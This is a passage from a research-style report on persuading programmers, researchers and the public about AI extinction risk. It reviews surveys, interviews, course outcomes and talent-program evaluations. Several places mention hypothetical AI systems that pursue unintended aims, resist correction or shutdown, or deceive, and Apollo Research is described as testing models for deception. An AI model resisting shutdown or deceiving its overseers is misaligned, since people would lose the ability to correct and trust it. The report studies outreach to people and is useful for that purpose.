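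People were less likely to take him seriously if he began with extinction. He found this understandable, because he is skeptical himself when someone tells him that overuse of fertilizer will end civilization. He can't think of how that would happen, and a newcomer to AI risk is in the same position. Some listeners also suspected a "Pascal's mugging," or pressing people to act on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

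They were more interested in specific technical problems. Hobbhahn would explain that nobody can see clearly inside a neural network, or that a system may behave badly in situations unlike its training data. He also had a simpler pitch, asking people to consider how good GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already was and how fast such models were improving, then to imagine one ten years later that nobody understood or could control. This was usually enough to make them think that someone should work on the problem.

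He also stopped trying to convince people and started explaining why some researchers worry. Before that, most conversations felt like failures, since hardly anyone makes a big career change after one chat. He was also less willing to listen to criticism, some of which was useful because academics noticed steps he had skipped.

Hobbhahn judged the reactions himself, and people may be polite to a colleague standing beside a poster. He thought the conversations had become much easier over about three years, but he couldn't tell how much was due to his better pitch, his higher standing as a doctoral student or the progress of AI. He also found that people who agreed with him rarely changed what they did.

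Another advocate, who speaks mostly to engineers working on military, space and public health systems, met even less resistance. The advocate describes problems such as AI systems following their instructions literally but in ways nobody wanted, and adds only at the end that the same problems could be catastrophic in much more powerful systems. Many engineers reached that conclusion on their own. When the advocate offered the usual reassurance that nobody would be stupid enough to deploy such a system without safeguards, the engineers tended to reject it immediately. The advocate remembered real pushback only after starting with long-term risks, or from people who already associated the subject with Yudkowsky or effective altruism.

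These engineers are closer to a general technology audience than Hobbhahn's academics are, but they have an unusual reason to agree. They already think about failure all day because their customers won't use a system unless it is extremely reliable. The speaker mainly wanted them to do more about the safety of current AI, and expected researchers at a commercial startup to be harder to persuade.

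A listener can also accept every example and still reject the conclusion. New technologies often fail in odd ways, and engineers usually fix the faults before anyone relies on the product for important work. To explain why AI might be different, the speaker has to argue that a system could have aims its makers did not intend and could resist correction, which many technologists reject. The speaker raised the objection first and discussed it if the audience didn't refute it themselves. One reader of the account had also found that most people agreed when the case was presented this way, but could not think of anyone outside effective altruism who had then acted differently.

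Organizations give similar advice for everyday conversations. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting with shared values, such as wanting cars not to blow up, before getting to "the alignment problem." Even ControlAI, which built its campaign on telling politicians about extinction, advises supporters in *Talking to friends and the public* to begin with what the listener already cares about. The main disagreement is about what to say next, and whether a speaker who thinks extinction is likely should ever leave it out.

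### Saying what one believes

Soares (2025), MIRI's president, thinks speakers leave out the risk of extinction far too often. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that listeners pick up a speaker's attitude. If an advocate mentions extinction with embarrassment, listeners will treat it as an embarrassing belief, but they are more likely to take it seriously if the advocate presents it as a serious and widely shared concern. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. They toned down their message for the official, and went no further than saying that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it could start in as little as three years.

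Soares's main evidence is the response to advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Almost everyone they reached through a personal connection also responded well. The people he approached who work in AI gave much less support than the national security professionals did. Most declined to comment, perhaps because they worried about their employers, were busy, or disliked the book.

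Soares also disagreed with a friend who helped write SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The friend thought the veto proved him wrong, since the bill had apparently been slightly too controversial already. Soares thought politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of a young industry because the drafters had not spelled out its purpose. He admitted that the veto could not settle the question, because he and his friend could each explain it.

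Soares's advice is about what people say, not how forcefully they say it. A speaker can tell a senator, "you don't have to agree with me," and offer to discuss the reasons another time. Soares objects when people who think the danger is large argue that it deserves attention even if the chance is very small. Hobbhahn had also noticed that listeners distrust this kind of appeal. He left extinction out unless people asked, whereas Soares would tell them that the chance isn't small.

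Several readers objected to Soares's suggestion that advocates present the danger as obvious. One wrote that if a claim is not obvious to the listener, treating it as obvious makes the listener wonder whether the speaker thinks they're an idiot, and makes it harder to ask for reasons. This reader preferred to state concerns plainly while signaling which ones are easier to accept. For instance, it is easier to persuade someone that AI will matter enormously than that an AI might want to take people's resources. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners already believe. Another reader pointed out that most of his examples of good statements began with "I" and left the listener free to disagree, which is similar to Hobbhahn's advice to explain.

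Adapting the message also raises a question of honesty. When advocates discussed how to reach machine-learning researchers, one suggested starting with ideas that fit what a researcher already believes and letting the implications emerge over several months. Another was alarmed because the technique works equally well for leading people to false conclusions. The first replied that directing someone's attention to a topic leaves them free to reach a different conclusion, and that he would be happy for skeptics to try it on him. *How to talk to people about AI threat*, a guide to one-to-one conversations, advises adjusting an explanation to the listener but never using a misleading argument, because the other side has far more resources to produce such arguments.

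### What machine-learning researchers liked to read

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns tested introductory readings on 28 researchers selected at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated each reading from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The researchers most liked a series of technical essays by Jacob Steinhardt, an established machine-learning researcher, followed by a recorded talk by Gates and an article by the language-model researcher Sam Bowman. They tended not to like an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard with current methods, and they liked a long report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith even less. In their comments, they often asked for experimental evidence and said they wanted to hear from AI researchers. They complained about philosophical approaches,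 speculation and an emphasis on fear.

Gates and Burns concluded that material popular among advocates may not work for researchers, and that researchers need more short technical introductions written by people in their own field. The researchers' preferences fit Hobbhahn's experience, except that he had found that explaining the core arguments in as much detail as Cotra does usually worked well. Perhaps people accept the same argument more easily in conversation, where they can ask questions, than in an essay by someone they have never heard of.

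The ratings measure approval, and several people who discussed the results doubted that approval is much evidence of persuasion. Steinhardt's series contains little about AI risk, barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about extinction. One critic said an article with nothing about AI risk could have won. Another guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a field and how catastrophic failures might happen.

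A high agreement score is hard to interpret for the same reason. A researcher who already thinks large models behave unpredictably might give an essay making that point 6 out of 7 without changing their mind. The same researcher might give an essay on extinction only 3, yet have moved from certainty that the idea is nonsense to mild doubt. Telling these cases apart requires asking the same question before and after the reading, as Field did. The AI specialists in his survey rated Stuart Russell's text the most convincing, but it did not clearly change their views more than the survey's other readings did.

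Another problem is that the readings differed in several ways at once. Steinhardt's essays were more technical and less alarming than Carlsmith's report, and Steinhardt had a better reputation among machine-learning researchers. One participant suggested swapping the authors' names to see whether researchers would call Cotra's essay less speculative if they thought a fellow researcher had written it. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but doubted there would be enough time, money or access to researchers to test it.

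### Ninety-seven interviews

Gates had already collected better evidence of lasting change by interviewing 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and 92 of the researchers had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the alignment problem and of the argument that AI would resist being shut down. They were fairly evenly split on both. Some expected engineers to solve alignment in the normal course of their work, and others thought testing or human oversight would catch any problem.

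Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees, and 82 replied. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* reports that 51 percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new in their work. Because 95 percent of those emailed replied, the result can't come mainly from enthusiasts answering while skeptics ignored the email. If the 51 percent refers to the 82 who replied, about 42 people reported a lasting effect. That would be 43 percent of all the interviewees even if none of the other 15 had one.

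It is less clear what the effect was. The yes-or-no question was "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" A researcher could answer yes after becoming more worried, after deciding on reflection that the arguments were weak, or after learning only that alignment research exists.

During the interviews, Gates had also asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 (41 percent) said they had. The true share was probably lower, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who seemed frustrated. More people later reported a lasting effect than had reported changing their minds, which suggests that many of the lasting effects were mild. The two answers were correlated (0.49), so people who said they had changed their minds were probably not just being agreeable at the time.

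The study had no comparison group of researchers who had talked to Gates about something else. Interest in AI was growing in 2022, and some researchers may have credited the interview with a change that would have happened anyway. They were also replying to their interviewer, so yes was the more polite answer. These biases could account for a good part of the 51 percent, though probably not all of it.

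Little about the researchers predicted who would report an effect. Neither their forecasts for human-level AI nor their initial sympathy for the arguments did. Those who had never heard of AI safety may have been somewhat more affected, but Gates found it hard to tell. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, which is some evidence against the idea that only weaker scientists accept them. However, Gates checked a great many such relationships, so some would have appeared by chance.

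Researchers seemed to worry about human-level AI almost only if they believed it would arrive. At some point in the interview, 30 of them said it never would, but nine of those also gave a date for its arrival, apparently after reconsidering. An interviewer can uncover and test such an assumption in an hour of questions and answers, which is not possible in an essay.

Another interviewer might not do as well. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates lists some things that probably helped, including a friendly manner, familiarity with the arguments and a research post at Stanford. A volunteer approaching programmers at a trade fair would lack that standing and might have only five minutes to talk.

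### A book talk at Harvard

One careful survey has measured people's views before and after they heard the plain message. On March 11, 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models absorb human values from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

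About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept theirs the same. The results varied with how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
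| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

People answered by choosing one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate averages. The 12-point rise among people with a little familiarity therefore means that nine of the 15 moved up about one range. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people moving down about one range each. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found some of the counterarguments more persuasive than other people did, but two people are too few to show anything about experts in general.

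Nobody heard a different talk for comparison, so the survey can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of spending an hour focused on AI risk. Some people may also have guessed which answer the organizers hoped for, though the survey was anonymous. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the paper, so he had reason to want a positive result. Kestin's involvement and the open description of the method reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

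Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left early because they were unimpressed. If none of the 40 changed their estimates, the average rise for everyone who took the first survey would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The organizers also waited until after the event to ask people how familiar they had been with the subject beforehand. Someone who had just learned a lot might have underestimated how much they had known, which would make newcomers appear more persuadable than they were.

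The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and already thought the chance of catastrophe was about 50 percent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average answer to a similar question was 16.2 percent and the median was 5 percent. A talk that moves people from 50 to 57 percent may have no effect on an engineer who starts at 2 percent and didn't come out of interest in the topic. There was also no later survey to show whether the rise lasted.

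Despite these faults, the event is some evidence against the view that plain talk about extinction puts people off. Only six of the 89 lowered their estimates, and more probably would have if many had found the talk absurd. The share who agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, in the wording of the 2023 extinction statement, rose from 93 percent before the event to 96 percent afterward.

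### Experiments with the general public

Larger studies of people with no particular technical background have mostly found that a short text can raise concern about AI, at least for a few minutes.

For *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short explanations of AI risk. They spent an average of three minutes on the whole task, and 79 percent then said they were more concerned about catastrophe. Wilson concluded that changing attitudes is "highly tractable." But 20 of the 100 were his friends and family, no control group read an unrelated text, and he asked people only afterward how their views had changed. They could choose one answer for less concern, one for no change and three for more concern. The 27 percent who chose "slightly more concerned" could easily include people whose views had barely changed but who wanted to be helpful. The story of a gradual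 loss of control scored highest, but the differences between the four texts were small enough to be chance.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a longer reading and asked questions before and after it. Of their 815 American participants, 97 read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic and other severe risks from AI. Afterwards, these readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The researchers reported the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors. The answers about AI's effect on society were over 147,000 times as likely if views had changed as if they had not, and the answers about safety testing were about 37 times as likely.

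The result was inconclusive on the question of whether humans might lose control of AI, which is much closer to the argument advocates want to convey. Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after on that topic and on safety testing, which may have hidden or exaggerated some changes. Still, a frightening text can lower people's opinion of AI without convincing them of the specific claim that worries advocates. An organizer who asks only about general concern would count those readers as successes.

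The other 718 participants read ordinary explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Half of these texts described the software in human terms, such as thinking and making decisions, and half avoided such terms. The wording made little or no difference to people's opinions. This suggests that changing a few words matters less than changing the content, though the texts were neutral about AI, and specialists may care more about terminology than the public does.

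Vivid examples seem to help. In an experiment led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a danger from AI, such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem. All the stories raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most effective was a fictional story, set in the future, about someone harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent. The researchers recognized that the finding is awkward for advocates, because extinction has no past victims to describe. Such stories might also fail with researchers like the 28 who rated Gates and Burns's readings, since they had complained about speculation and appeals to fear.

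The source of a message may matter to the public too. *AI X-risk in the News* measured people's concern before and after they saw various news items. An item from The Economist raised concern by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the study suggested that trusted outlets may be more persuasive. This could be an effect of reputation, as could the researchers' preference for authors from their own field, but the trusted outlets may instead have made better arguments.

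Critics in technology often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested this claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people and found no such distraction. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterward. Advocates therefore have less reason to fear that mentioning extinction to programmers who care about bias or surveillance will make them care less about those problems.

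But warning about extinction may be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. This is evidence about what moves the public to join a campaign, and a programmer could find the extinction argument convincing without wanting to join one.

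AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a design that would suit technical audiences. Researchers surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. They asked each person how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or something similar, presented one of eleven arguments, and then asked again. One of the eleven was a control, which is useful because some people change their answer just from being asked twice. The researchers called the poll "small and scrappy" and the results "very confusing."

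### What this means for programmers and founders

None of these studies sampled programmers or founders as a group. The Harvard survey included 23 people who worked in a scientific field outside universities, some of whom may have been programmers, but Kestin and Soares did not report that group's results separately. The best evidence on working engineers is one speaker's account of his own talks. The evidence on founders and investors is weaker, consisting only of stories about famous individuals.

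The studies of machine-learning researchers probably give a rough idea of how programmers would respond, since both groups have technical training and have seen many exaggerated claims about new technology. But programmers have usually spent less time defending a view of where AI is heading, so they should find it easier to change their minds. Founders may have more to lose by changing theirs if their companies depend on investors who expect AI to advance as fast as possible.

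The interviews also predate ChatGPT. In early 2022, Gates had to persuade some researchers that human-level AI was possible. A programmer who now hands a day's work to an AI agent will need less persuading of that, and Hobbhahn had already noticed that better AI made his conversations easier. But few programmers today are hearing about AI risk for the first time. If the Harvard survey is a guide, a talk changes people less when they already know the argument, so each additional talk to a well-informed audience may achieve less than the one before.

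A long, friendly conversation with a knowledgeable person probably changes some technical people's views, perhaps for months. A single short reading seems to do much less. It is unclear whether an advocate should begin with present failures or with extinction, because the study supporting technical framing measured what people liked, and the survey supporting plain speaking had an audience that was already worried.

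### A trial that could settle it

A randomized trial could compare the two approaches. The organizers would recruit programmers for a study of talks about AI, without mentioning risk, and randomly assign each one to watch one of three 40-minute videos. In the first, a speaker starts with failures of current systems and works toward the danger of losing control. In the second, the same speaker starts by saying that AI could cause human extinction and then gives the reasons. The third is about AI in software development and doesn't mention catastrophe. The programmers would watch alone at home so that they couldn't influence each other, as colleagues in the same room might.

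The speaker could be a working engineer who also campaigns on AI risk. Half the viewers of each video would see an introduction that stresses the engineering, and the other half would see one that stresses the campaigning. Both introductions would be true, and comparing the two groups would measure how much the speaker's apparent background matters.

Everyone would answer questions before the video, straight afterward and six months later. The last survey should come from a separate organization and not mention the video, so that people have less reason to give polite answers. It should ask them how likely they think extinction is and have them explain why an AI might resist being switched off, because someone can report more worry without understanding the argument. It could also ask whether their country should hurry to build superintelligence first. If many more people said yes after one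 of the videos, that video would have spread the half-understood version of the argument that Karnofsky feared.

Suppose the organizers count a person as persuaded if they consider the danger serious after six months and can explain it correctly. Say 20 percent of the comparison group meet this standard, and the organizers want to be able to detect a rise to 30 percent. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

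(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

Three groups of 290 make 870 people. If only 60 percent answer the final survey, the trial has to start with about 1,450.

Comparing the two messages with each other takes many more people than comparing either one with no message, because the difference is probably smaller. To distinguish 25 percent from 30 percent, the organizers would need about 1,250 people in each group at the end. Founders are much harder to recruit, and a trial with 100 in each group could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 20 to 38 percent.

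Paying 1,450 programmers $50 each would cost $72,500, plus staff and videos. That is less than the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on media projects in one month.

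## Whether outreach brings people into useful work

People who accept the argument about AI risk often carry on as before. Hobbhahn noticed this among academics, and only 12 of the 82 researchers who answered Gates's follow-up said the interview had led them to do something new in their work. Someone who hears about the danger in a video still has to learn the subject, get some training, find a job and do something useful in it. Organizers and funders have tried to measure these steps, usually for their own programs. Much of their evidence concerns students and machine-learning researchers, and far less of it concerns mid-career programmers.

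### What a minute of attention is worth

Videos reach many strangers cheaply, but a donor who pays for one needs some idea of what their attention is worth. Chen and Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers*, tried to put a number on it. Austin Chen's organization, Manifund, raises money for such videos, so he had a stake in the answer. They proposed this measure, which they then divided by each channel's costs:

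Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the importance of the audience. A random person counts as 1, and someone about to choose a career counts for more. Qf is how well the video conveys something important, with Rob Miles's average video set at 1. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the rater most wants to spread. A rater who mainly wants viewers to change careers might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause in AI development.

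For Miles's channel, Marcus Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million minutes of viewing, assuming that people watch a third of each video. He knew of about $300,000 in grants over three years, so he assumed $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million. That makes 31.6 minutes per dollar. He gave the audience a weight of 12 and the other two factors a weight of 1:

31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1 ≈ 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar

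For comparison, paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

The result depends heavily on the value of 12. Abramovitch chose it after asking about 50 people to name AI safety creators, most of them at a San Francisco workspace and a local social event. Nearly everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But answers from people who socialize with AI safety researchers in San Francisco can't show how valuable Miles's typical viewer is. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI, suggested that people name Miles first because he started earliest.

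Trazzi also disputed the figures for his own TikTok channel in the discussion under *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, another posting of the same estimate. He said the estimate had undercounted the channel's viewing time by a factor of ten. With his corrected total of 4.15 million minutes and a cost of $26,000, the channel delivered about 160 minutes per dollar. The comparison with Miles's channel then depends on who chooses the weights.

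| Channel | Minutes per dollar | Weights | Combined weight | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 31.6 | Chen and Abramovitch | 12 | 379 |
| Miles | 31.6 | The same, but with an audience weight of 4 | 4 | 126 |
| Trazzi's TikTok | 160 | Chen and Abramovitch | About 0.1 | 16 |
| Trazzi's TikTok | 160 | Trazzi | About 1 | 160 |

With the original weights, Miles's channel is about 24 times as cost-effective as Trazzi's TikTok work. TikTok is more cost-effective if Trazzi rates his own work and Miles's audience is given a weight of 4, which is what Abramovitch gave the channel Rational Animations. Nobody has the evidence to say which weights are right. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which makes its own videos, thinks an hour of viewing could be worth between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour spent reading its website.

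Minutes watched may also be a poor measure of whether a video leads people to act. Trazzi pointed to a video on the channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email politicians. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one per 40 views. He believed that a Rational Animations video made with the same campaign had led to far fewer emails from 1.4 million views. However, an email takes only seconds to send, so email counts may not show whether a video leads people to change careers, which may happen years later.

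### After the first conversation

In July 2022, Gates announced the AI Safety Field Building Hub, an attempt to turn conversations with researchers into a larger program. The FTX Future Fund paid for it, and it lasted about six months. The Hub released most of the interview transcripts and ran the reading study with Burns, which took each of the 28 researchers about five hours. Afterward, eight of them seemed fairly or very interested in alignment and two seemed actively aggravated, and Gates wanted a better ratio before expanding.

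The hub failed at two of its main aims. It rarely took up projects suggested by others, because Gates usually preferred the existing ones and knew few people who could run new ones. It was also supposed to mentor newcomers to field-building, but Gates found hiring, judging and training people stressful and preferred to work with peers. Talking to others in the field left Gates with "a healthy amount of confusion" about strategy.

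Gates wanted to know how many people had become interested enough to do alignment research who otherwise would not have. The hub never tried to assess this, and Gates admitted being too lazy to work out how. Gates also didn't know where interested researchers should go next. There was little for them to do before committing to a full course, and no obvious set of papers for those who already specialized in an area of machine learning.

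Arkose tried to bring machine-learning professionals into AI safety work through one-on-one calls, and its staff spoke with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. It reported that 78 percent of those who gave feedback said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52 percent gave feedback, so if the call did nothing for the others, the share falls to 41 percent of everyone called. People also answered immediately after the call, before they could know whether they would follow through. Arkose closed because it could not raise money. Funders mostly gave no reason, and its staff could only guess that they feared putting senior researchers off AI safety.

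### What one course achieved

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows a group of students for about two years. BlueDot accepted 342 of 450 applicants to an online course that Richard Ngo designed. It judged from their applications that 18 of them already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 its staff searched for the alumni online, sent them a survey and concluded that 123 were working on AI safety more or less full-time, an increase of 105.

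BlueDot claims to have caused only some of the 105 career changes. Eighty-five of these people already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied, and BlueDot believes the course helped them find good roles sooner. The other 20 had other career plans or none. BlueDot thinks most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, although in its conclusion it says this of all 20.

The course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. That is £1,400 for each of the 105 people, or £7,500 for each of the 20. Even the higher figure is cheap if it's right. But ChatGPT came out between the applications and the count, and it could have changed many people's career plans by itself. BlueDot also did not reliably know who had attended the 2022 sessions or done the reading, so its 123 successes may include people who hardly took the course.

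Helping people start sooner could still be valuable. If the 85 started an average of six months early, the course added about 42 years of work. If the 20 each stay in the field for five years, it added 100 years. BlueDot did not report how much time the 85 saved, so it is unclear which group accounts for more of the added work.

### How people remember getting in

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) argues that recruiting is often more valuable than doing the work oneself. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly to bring people into work on AI risk. If a researcher spends a few weeks persuading an equally talented friend to enter the field for life, the field loses a few weeks of research and gains a career's worth. This multiplier argument depends on the friend being persuadable and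 finding something useful to do.

Bergal's evidence that people can be persuaded comes from surveys in 2020 and 2023 of people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In 2023, respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers without prompts, and 60 percent named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding. Among 329 people, 25 percent named a university group, 20 percent named 80,000 Hours, 12 percent named effective altruism conferences and 11 percent named Yudkowsky's writing.

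Bergal acknowledges that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the recruiting organizations, and that respondents may have thought of Coefficient's grantees because Coefficient was asking. Like MIRI's 2013 tracing of first contacts, the survey leaves out people who encountered outreach but went into other work, such as those who attended a university group and then went into banking.

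Only five of the 329 people in Bergal's survey named BlueDot's online course, then called AGI Safety Fundamentals, as an influence. The survey mainly reflects influences from 2020 to 2022, so it was early to measure the course's effect on its 2022 students. Still, some alumni whom a course counts as successes may not consider it especially important to their careers.

Personal contact comes up repeatedly in the career stories that Bergal collected. Adam Kaufman, now at the nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks that talking to its head at a student retreat probably got him his job. Max Nadeau planned a three-day visit to the San Francisco area, stayed six weeks and got an internship. Neel Nanda, who now leads research at Google DeepMind, nearly took a job in finance. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to stop waiting for certainty, and three internships showed him what safety work was like.

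Bergal chose these stories to illustrate success, and university was an important stage in most of them. A programmer with children can't easily stay six extra weeks in California. Still, organizers who see many participants have reached a similar view. Kairos, which runs several training programs, considers short in-person workshops the best way it knows to get people who already understand the subject into full-time work. Coefficient gave Kairos $50 million in 2026, so these opinions aren't independent.

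### Several programs, one person

Hobbhahn has since become one of the field's success stories. Someone gave him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. In 2022 a grant let him start safety research with less worry about money. He then joined MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, and in 2023 he founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He says Apollo would not exist without MATS, but he also credits the grant, people who encouraged him and Apollo's first donors, so several people and organisations can truthfully say they helped.

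Adding up the recruits that each program claims can make recruitment look much cheaper than it is. Suppose 60 people take jobs in AI safety after taking part in one or more of four programs, each with a budget of $300,000. Of the 60, 40 had belonged to a student group, 35 had taken an online course, 25 had attended a workshop and 30 had held a research fellowship. If each program counts all of its former participants, the four report 130 successes for 60 people. Suppose also that 30 of the 60 would have entered the field anyway, and that for 15 of the other 30 jobs the employer had another candidate who was just as good.

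| What the funder counts | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Successes that the four programs report | 130 | $9,200 |
| People who took jobs | 60 | $20,000 |
| People who would not otherwise have entered the field | 30 | $40,000 |
| Those whose employer had no equally good candidate | 15 | $80,000 |

Estimating each program's counterfactual effect separately can still give the wrong total. If a person needed both the course and the fellowship, each program's effect correctly includes that person, so adding the effects counts them twice. If either program would have been enough, closing only one would change nothing, so each has an effect of zero, even though closing both would lose the person. A funder who supports all four programs has to estimate what would happen if several of them closed together.

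### The applicants nobody followed

Laura Thomas-Walters checked the published results of 17 training programs in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026). Thomas-Walters evaluates programs professionally, is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the 17. None of the programs had published a comparison between participants and similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, now says a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months," but does not define an impactful role. Its report on the 2022 course was much clearer.

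Programs that discuss what participants would have done without them rely on the participants' own accounts. In an alumni survey by MATS, 10 percent said the program had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, says that 78 percent thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. That figure combines people who thought this probable with people who thought it only possible, and only 46 percent of alumni answered. Thomas-Walters was most struck that 30 percent would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined might well have entered the field without the program.

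Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who narrowly got into a program with those who narrowly missed. Reviewers can't reliably judge small differences in promise, so the two groups should be very similar apart from the program. Researchers could then look up who was working full-time on AI safety eighteen months later, without a survey.

Most programs are too small to compare applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out on their own data. Suppose 70 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second end up in the field. By the usual formula, a simple comparison needs about 90 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. If ten people in each class only just got in, a program would need nine classes, or nine programs would have to pool their results.

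One organizer objected that a program for fifteen people exists mainly for its best three, whose later work may matter more than everyone else's combined. A study comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth would miss this. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right, so the study would be most useful for deciding whether to add places.

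Kidd objected instead that choosing fellows at random, as some readers proposed, could waste the time of scarce mentors. MATS mainly tries to speed up people who are already strong, and he thinks AI will match people in general ability within a few years. The near-miss study needs no random selection, and looking up past applicants would take no mentor's time. Kidd also said that Coefficient had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results.

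### Whether there is a job at the end

By one count from September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. The person who made the count listed 115 organizations and guessed from their websites how many staff worked on the subject. A researcher at Berkeley said his center had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. Someone at a Cambridge institute thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. The total is therefore rough, but *Building the field of AI safety* gives a similar figure of over a thousand in 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017.

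Training has grown even faster. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice the size of the whole field a year earlier. Some people attend more than one fellowship, but many graduates will still not find a job in AI safety.

The skills of recruits therefore matter more than their number. In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked 54 AI safety experts which groups the field most needed, and 19 answered. Information security experts came first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. The organizers warned that the answers came from experts whom experienced staff at the center already knew. The result is still encouraging for outreach to technology workers, since they include security engineers.

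By late 2025, the main shortage was of people who could supervise others. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organizations could not take on many talented juniors because too few senior researchers had time to train them. AI tools were making the shortage worse, since experienced engineers notice when a model writes bad code and juniors often accept it. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (2025) argues that most programs select and train researchers, even though advocacy and running organizations are more neglected. Kairos reached a similar view in 2026 and began recruiting more generalists.

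Experienced people have trouble getting into AI safety work too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to join the field, some of them from technology, and 7 people who hire or place candidates. One organization received 670 applications for a single post. Another routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified to advance. One person with about fifteen years in digital products found that organizations could not think of any way to use those skills. The interviewers found most of the professionals through an earlier article about hiring problems, so people with complaints were more likely to take part. Some candidates with impressive résumés did badly when employers tested them.

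If an employer already has 20 good candidates for a post, persuading another programmer to apply achieves very little. Recruiting a rare security expert or someone who can start and run a new organization could make a large difference. The multiplier argument works best for such people, but a general talk at a software company is not an obvious way to find them.

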